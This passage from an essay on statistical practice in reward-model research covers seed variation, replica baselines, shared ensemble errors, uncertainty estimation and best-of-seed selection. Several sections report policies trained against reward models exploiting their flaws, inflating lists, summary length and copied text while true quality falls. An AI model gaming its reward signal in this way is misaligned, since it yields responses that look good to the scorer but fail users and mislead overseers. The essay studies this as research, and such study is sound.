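The finding that the two data sources give similar results has the weakest support. Showing similarity requires an interval around the difference, which one run per cell can't provide. The two sources also supply different numbers of pairs, so no cell in one matches a cell in the other.

The repeated runs are also less independent than they look. If all the runs on one base model used the same seed, they may have started with the same randomly initialized reward head. Any bias from that head could then persist however much data was used.

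Other results in the paper suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma models did, and the gap between the Qwen and Llama models remained even with the most data. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training included a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

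The missing measurement would take little compute by the standards of the field. Training four more seeds for each base model at 53,000 and 106,000 pairs would require 16 adapter runs on models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. That would give five replicas per arm, which is enough for an exact test, and the training code is public.

### Reward models and their own base model's text

*RewardBench 2* reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. The researchers collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models, and each reward model ranked the eight responses to every prompt. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the Llama and Qwen groups showed the same preference for their own text. The pattern also held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

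This comparison uses many training runs, and its error bars show the spread across models in each group instead of across prompts. The runs are not replicas, because they vary in learning rate, number of passes and data as well as seed, but a tendency that holds across such varied runs is unlikely to come from the seed.

This is less certain for reward models in general, because there are only three families. Three groups of reward models can be matched with three families of text in six ways, so the smallest possible p-value for the general claim is 1/6. Tulu 3 also comes from Llama 3.1, so there are even fewer independent cases.

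The paper's claims about benchmark scores are easier to check against variation between seeds. The reward models that the researchers used for reinforcement learning include two pairs of runs, and within each pair the base model, data, learning rate and number of passes are the same. The average scores are 72.9 and 71.9 in one pair and 60.0 and 59.1 in the other. If only the seed differs within each pair, these gaps imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, not far from the 1.1 points that Melikidze and colleagues measured with five seeds.

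By that standard, the half-point lead of the best Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct model (73.3) over the best Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model (72.8) is not evidence of a real difference. The 4.6-point lead of that Llama model over the best one built on Tulu's supervised checkpoint is probably real. *RewardBench 2* also reports that Safety scores drop from 89.8 for reward models built on Tulu's supervised checkpoint to about 86 for those built on its later stages, and says that this matches the abilities of the checkpoints. But the drop is less than four points, and single runs would need to differ by about ten to make the seed an unlikely explanation.

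### A bias that comes from the data

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the work on Llama and Gemma. They trained reward models from seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. To test for bias, they put a short statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same response and recorded which version the reward model scored higher. An unbiased model would score each version higher half the time.

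A model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit users' preferences among legal advice preferred the response with "I am a woman" to the one without it 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when that statement preceded the worse of two responses and the better one had no prefix.

Before preference training, the base models had different biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models converged, and all favoured "woman" over both "man" and no prefix. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

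The researchers tuned the learning rate for each base model and report one reward model for each combination of base and data, with no seed replicas. They dropped the smallest model from most of the analysis because of its low accuracy. The conclusion about direction is still well supported, because the other six models started from different weights yet agreed on gender across four Reddit datasets. On Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the responses, these models preferred no prefix to either statement. The test format was the same, so it can't explain the change.

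There is less evidence for claims about which base model is more robust. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the bias better, citing Llama 2 13B. On the legal-advice data, it preferred one prefix over another less strongly than Llama 2 7B did (for gender, the average deviation from even odds was 0.374 for 13B and 0.441 for 7B). But the prefixes changed the accuracy of 13B slightly more, by an average of 5.8 points for gender and 7.7 for race, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for 7B. With one run per model, any of these differences could come from the seed.

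The results on prefixes and on agency words are compatible. The Reddit responses come from people who often describe themselves, so the preference data may contain a strong signal about such statements that every base model can learn. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are much further from ordinary preference data, and the features that a reward model inherits have more influence there. Neither study tested this explanation.

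### A study that reran its training

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show what a seed baseline adds to research on values. They studied language models that answer survey questions, not reward models. The training data mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models in five ways, combining supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and a form of reinforcement learning.

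Their main measure, the agreement score, is the number of answers that match one group's majority divided by the number that match either group's majority. They found that training usually exaggerates an imbalance in the data. After supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, data with 60% Democratic answers gave an agreement score of 0.72, and data with 40% gave 0.26.

To check this, they repeated every path with two more seeds, which changed the data order, the adapters' starting weights and the sampling in reinforcement learning. Three base models, five paths, eleven mixtures and three seeds gave 495 final models. The typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the base model and path. For supervised fine-tuning of Llama it was 0.042, so the excess of 0.12 to 0.14 in the example is about three standard deviations. The same pattern appeared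 under all three seeds.

These figures also let a reader judge comparisons that the researchers did not test. For a difference between two single runs to be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed about 0.03 where the standard deviation across seeds is 0.012, and about 0.21 where it is 0.076. The smallest and largest deviations both come from the same base model, OLMo-2-7B, trained with different recipes. The seed spread measured on one recipe can therefore greatly underestimate the spread on another, even with the same base model and test.

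Liu and colleagues repeated their runs with different seeds only for political party, and only on questions whose paraphrases appeared in the training data. The spread across seeds could be wider on unfamiliar questions. They also did not repeat the runs behind their finding that a small model trained on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks picks up the larger model's political and other leanings. The average gaps in that experiment were only one to six percentage points, although they had the same sign across all the groups they compared.

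### A checklist for readers

1. Count the training runs in each arm. Prompts, words and pairs of models do not add to this number.
2. Find out what differed between the runs. Fixed seeds, shared starting weights and reward models that descend from one another all reduce the number of independent draws.
3. Compare the p-value with the smallest one that the number of models allows. If it is lower, the test counted something else, and the degrees of freedom may reveal what.
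4. Check whether the models that suggested the hypothesis are also the ones that tested it.
5. Look for other differences between the arms, such as size, developer, tuning or number of updates.
6. Separate direction from size. A direction that recurs in many runs can stand without replicas, but the size of a gap, a threshold or a claim of no difference can't.
7. Look for a seed spread of the same quantity, on similar prompts and with a similar recipe. If the paper has none, treat one from elsewhere as a rough guide.
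8. Match the claim to what varied. Replicas on two checkpoints support a claim about those checkpoints, while a claim about a model family needs several pretraining runs, and a claim about all base models needs many families.

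## What agreement between replicas cannot show

A low seed spread means that retraining would give nearly the same result, but that result could still be wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare retraining with a new seed to measuring an object twice to check a ruler's precision. If the ruler's marks are too close together, both measurements are too large by the same amount, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Replicas share a base model and preference data, so they can likewise agree on a wrong preference.

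### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in policies trained with reinforcement learning against the average score of five reward models. These models had different pretraining seeds, which made them more diverse than ordinary replicas. The researchers compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and with the outputs of policies trained against each reward model alone.

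On the Helpfulness task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. During training, the share of lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its five members. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On XSum/NLI, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries quickly became shorter and fewer of them contained numbers, which avoids numerical errors but may leave out information the reader needs.

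Averaging did not prevent these changes, because the members rewarded the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the policies with a larger T5 evaluator and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. They found more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse when they used PaLM 2.

### Why replicas agree far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce text on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

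A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every replica has learned to reward length, and the reward for an extra 100 words has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across replicas. Other differences between replicas add random variation to every margin, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table applies the earlier normal formula to pairs that differ only in length.

| Extra words in the longer response | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Chance that two replicas conflict |
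|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 47% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.67 | under 0.001% |

If the extra words add nothing, the longest response should not rank first, yet the replicas almost always agree in ranking it there. The standard deviation grows with length, but the mean grows much faster. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean leaves a margin of 2.3 in the last row, compared with 0.2 in the second, so a policy trained on this more cautious score would still get a higher score by writing more. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this and other ways of combining scores, and found that the choice usually made little difference.

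### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. They write each model's score as the sum of the response's true quality, that model's error and an offset for the prompt. If five reward models all overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better and the models were right. Any statistic calculated from the scores, including the flip rate, is therefore the same in both cases.

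Shared errors also limit the value of adding models. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. In an audit of evaluators from three model families, Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8.

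The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model. They show that random mistakes in such a yardstick look exactly like errors shared by every evaluator. Two yardsticks with independent mistakes would solve this problem, but good ones are hard to find. The two learned models they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. To check for shared errors, a team needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements, problems with checkable answers, or pairs in which length or format varies while quality stays the same.

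Shared errors do less harm when they affect both sides of a comparison. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines language models that simulate human users in different countries. The simulators all shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries, so it cancels in comparisons between countries. Disagreement between simulators was also a better sign of error in estimates of differences between countries than in estimates of absolute levels.

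Agreement between replicas also cannot reveal shared errors when two arms of reward models are compared. If every replica in both arms overrates lists by one point, the gap between the arms does not change. If only one arm's replicas overrate lists, the gap is real and repeatable, but agreement within each arm cannot show which arm is right.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble is more likely to be wrong where its members disagree. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. The members of each ensemble had differently initialized heads and usually trained on different random halves of the data.

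For each test comparison, Gleave and Irving measured the variance of the ensemble members' predictions and how far the ensemble's predicted probabilities were from the true ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. They calculate that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Giving members different halves of the data made no significant difference.

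The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so a prediction made with 70% confidence was right about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated overall even when disagreement among its members does little to identify which predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which human comparisons to train on. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, selecting up to 4,096 in total. Across five seeds, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

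In a newer experiment, reported in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) found a clearer relationship between disagreement and accuracy. They trained five preference models, each of which reads both responses together and gives a probability that the first is better. A language model provided the labels, and its judgments were treated as correct. On 37,614 new comparisons, the ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth where the models disagreed least and 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most.

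Disagreement was still far from a reliable predictor of errors. A randomly chosen error had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of the errors, and the ensemble was wrong on 8% of the comparisons where its members agreed most. The members also trained on different prompts from one another, which should make their disagreement more informative than disagreement among replicas trained on identical data.

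Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies together, one to write responses that provoke disagreement and the other to write responses that resist it. The average variance of the ensemble's predictions rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Among comparisons above the same disagreement threshold, roughly 44% were errors before this training and 30% after it. The same amount of disagreement can therefore occur with different error rates on different texts, so a higher flip rate on one set of prompts does not prove the reward models are less accurate there.

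### Comparing methods of estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains 20 small heads on a frozen base model, and the second trains eight LoRA adapters. The third applies 20 random dropout masks to a single model trained with direct preference optimisation, and the fourth uses a formula to calculate the uncertainty of a linear head. The researchers trained models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench.

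Each method gives every response a range of plausible scores. A prediction is confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. The researchers rank methods by

C⁺ / (T + 0.2F) − C⁻ / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and C⁺ and C⁻ are the shares that are confident and correct, and confident and incorrect.

The formula-based method did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 heads on one dataset. The base model and its size mattered most. Methods that freeze the base model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general-purpose language model.

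The ranking depends partly on how the score weighs confidence against accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time, and is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its incorrect ones, scores 0.37. If it were confident about everything, it would score 0.40, although its confidence would no longer help anyone find its errors. The researchers reduce this problem by setting limits on calibration error before choosing each method's training settings.

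In *RewardUQ*, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was below 0.1 for every method on two representative base models, and errors in the upper and lower bounds were below 0.01. The measure of bound error counts only bounds that are too tight, so a method that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have no error. The paper does not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies.

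### Why some ensemble results are more hopeful

The most encouraging results come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score under a reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. The researchers measured true quality with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which the earlier AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. The same model also labelled the training pairs. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

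They then trained five much smaller reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial head and the data order, so these were strict replicas. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With up to 12,500 responses to choose from, the ensembles improved the gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods needed a weight of only 0.01 on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

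Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the five reward models during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the models' mean reward, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to texts on which the replicas agreed.

These results seem to conflict with Gleave and Irving's, but the two studies measured different things. An ensemble can improve the choice of a response even if its disagreement is a poor guide to error, because averaging cancels part of each member's individual noise. That noise matters a great deal when a system picks the best of thousands of responses.

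The conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' results probably has more to do with the labels. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition, so if that model learned from its human data to overrate lists, replicas that also overrate lists count as correct. The researchers added random mistakes to the labels, whereas people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons simply learned to copy the opening sentences of articles. Its researchers suspected that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was easy to check for accuracy. Every replica trained on those labels would learn the same habit.

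Synthetic labels do not guarantee a hopeful result, since Gleave and Irving also used them when they measured the correlation between disagreement and error. Differences in pretraining don't explain the hopeful results either. Coste and colleagues built all five members on one pretrained model, which should have made their ensembles less diverse than those of Eisenstein and colleagues. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) even reports less overoptimisation with three linear heads on one shared network. That experiment also used a larger gold model as the judge, so it does not show whether such an ensemble would avoid errors learned from people.

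### When the baseline is too narrow

Replicas can share errors even when a team measures the seed spread correctly. The measurement can also be wrong, most simply because the replicas share too many of their weights. The ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen network are an extreme case, because their trainable weights make up only about one in 100,000 of the model's total.

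The spread between replicas depends on their starting point as well as the number of trainable weights. *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model that has already been trained as a reward model, and the ones it uses were trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Replicas that start from the same such model and train on another 62,000 pairs share one earlier training run, so the spread between them would not show how much that run could have varied. Ramé and colleagues trained the head briefly before the main training and started their reward models from the result, so the initial head was no longer random. These are sensible ways to build a good reward model, but they remove variation that a null baseline may need to include.

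Suppose a team compares two fully fine-tuned arms with five replicas each and finds a gap of 4 points. If the team estimates the seed standard deviation from replicas that differ only in their heads and gets 1 point, the gap is 6.3 standard errors. If the standard deviation under full fine-tuning is actually 3 points, the gap is only 2.1 standard errors and is not significant.

If the spread between replicas grows when more of the model can vary, that is a warning sign. A team that used a frozen network can check for this by retraining two or three replicas in full and comparing the flip rates on the same prompts. It should report how many weights it trained, which starting weights the replicas shared and how those starting weights were produced. The replicas must share no more than separate runs of the recipe being compared would.

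### When the baseline is too wide

One failed run can account for most of the spread across seeds. Suppose five replicas have held-out accuracies of 70.8%, 71.0%, 71.3%, 71.6% and 58.3%. Their standard deviation is 5.8 points, or 0.35 points without the last run. Including that run would hide differences between usable reward models.

A failed run usually has a final training loss close to 0.693, the value for a model that has learned nothing, or an accuracy far below the others. A summary statistic can hide such a run. Gleave and Irving give 95% intervals for the accuracy of their reward models across five seeds, which imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the model with 417 million parameters. The T5 reward models of similar size varied by less than a point on the same kind of task. The interval alone doesn't show whether the wider spread comes from one poor run or from moderate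 variation in all five.

Undertraining is harder to notice because it affects every replica. If training stops early, the random starting weights still have a large influence, as in the two-feature example. Held-out accuracy will often still be rising when training stops, and the flip rate between replicas will fall if training continues. The team can check by measuring both at several checkpoints from each run. However, if the reward models under comparison also stopped early, the wide spread between replicas is the correct baseline for them.

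A replica with normal accuracy and unusual scores for cautious answers should be kept in the baseline rather than excluded as a failed run. The baseline should measure this kind of variation, and removing it would make the baseline too narrow. The report should give every run's result, the number excluded from each arm, the exclusion rule, and the spread with and without the excluded runs.

### When the released model is the best of several seeds

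Developers sometimes train a reward model with several seeds and release the one with the highest score, so the released model is not typical of the models that training procedure produces. If scores across seeds follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

| Seeds trained | Expected lead of the best over the mean, in standard deviations | Chance that the best is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean |
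|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 39.7% |

Melikidze and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.036 on Safety, so the best of five seeds would be expected to score 0.042 above the average. Comparing each developer's best seed removes this bias only if both developers tried the same number of seeds and their models vary equally. Even if the two developers' models had the same average and spread, the best of 20 seeds would be expected to lead the best of five by 0.7 standard deviations.

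Selecting for one quantity also shifts others that are correlated with it. If a developer picks the most accurate of five replicas, and accuracy and caution have a correlation of 0.3 across seeds, the chosen model will on average be 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations more cautious than is typical for its recipe. If the two are unrelated, selecting for accuracy does not bias caution.

Selected models also vary less than ordinary ones. The best of five runs has a standard deviation about two-thirds that of a single run, so a baseline made from several models selected this way would be too narrow as well as too high.

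A reader who suspects that the released model was selected from several seeds for its score can test it on new prompts of the same kind. If its lead came from luck with the original test items, most of the lead will disappear, as it did for the image classifiers that Jordan retested. If the chosen seed produced a broad tendency, such as unusual caution, the lead will persist even though other seeds would not reproduce it. In that case, the only direct check is to retrain with the published recipe. If the released model beats nearly all the new replicas, it may have been selected.

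Developers can make this check unnecessary by reporting how many seeds they tried, how they chose among them, and the mean and standard deviation of all the runs as well as the best result. If only the best model is available but the number of seeds is known, a team can apply the same selection to its own replicas. For a model chosen from five, it could train 15 replicas, divide them randomly into three groups, and keep the best of each group by the developer's criterion. Three selected models are too few for a significance test, but they show how much selection alone can change the result.
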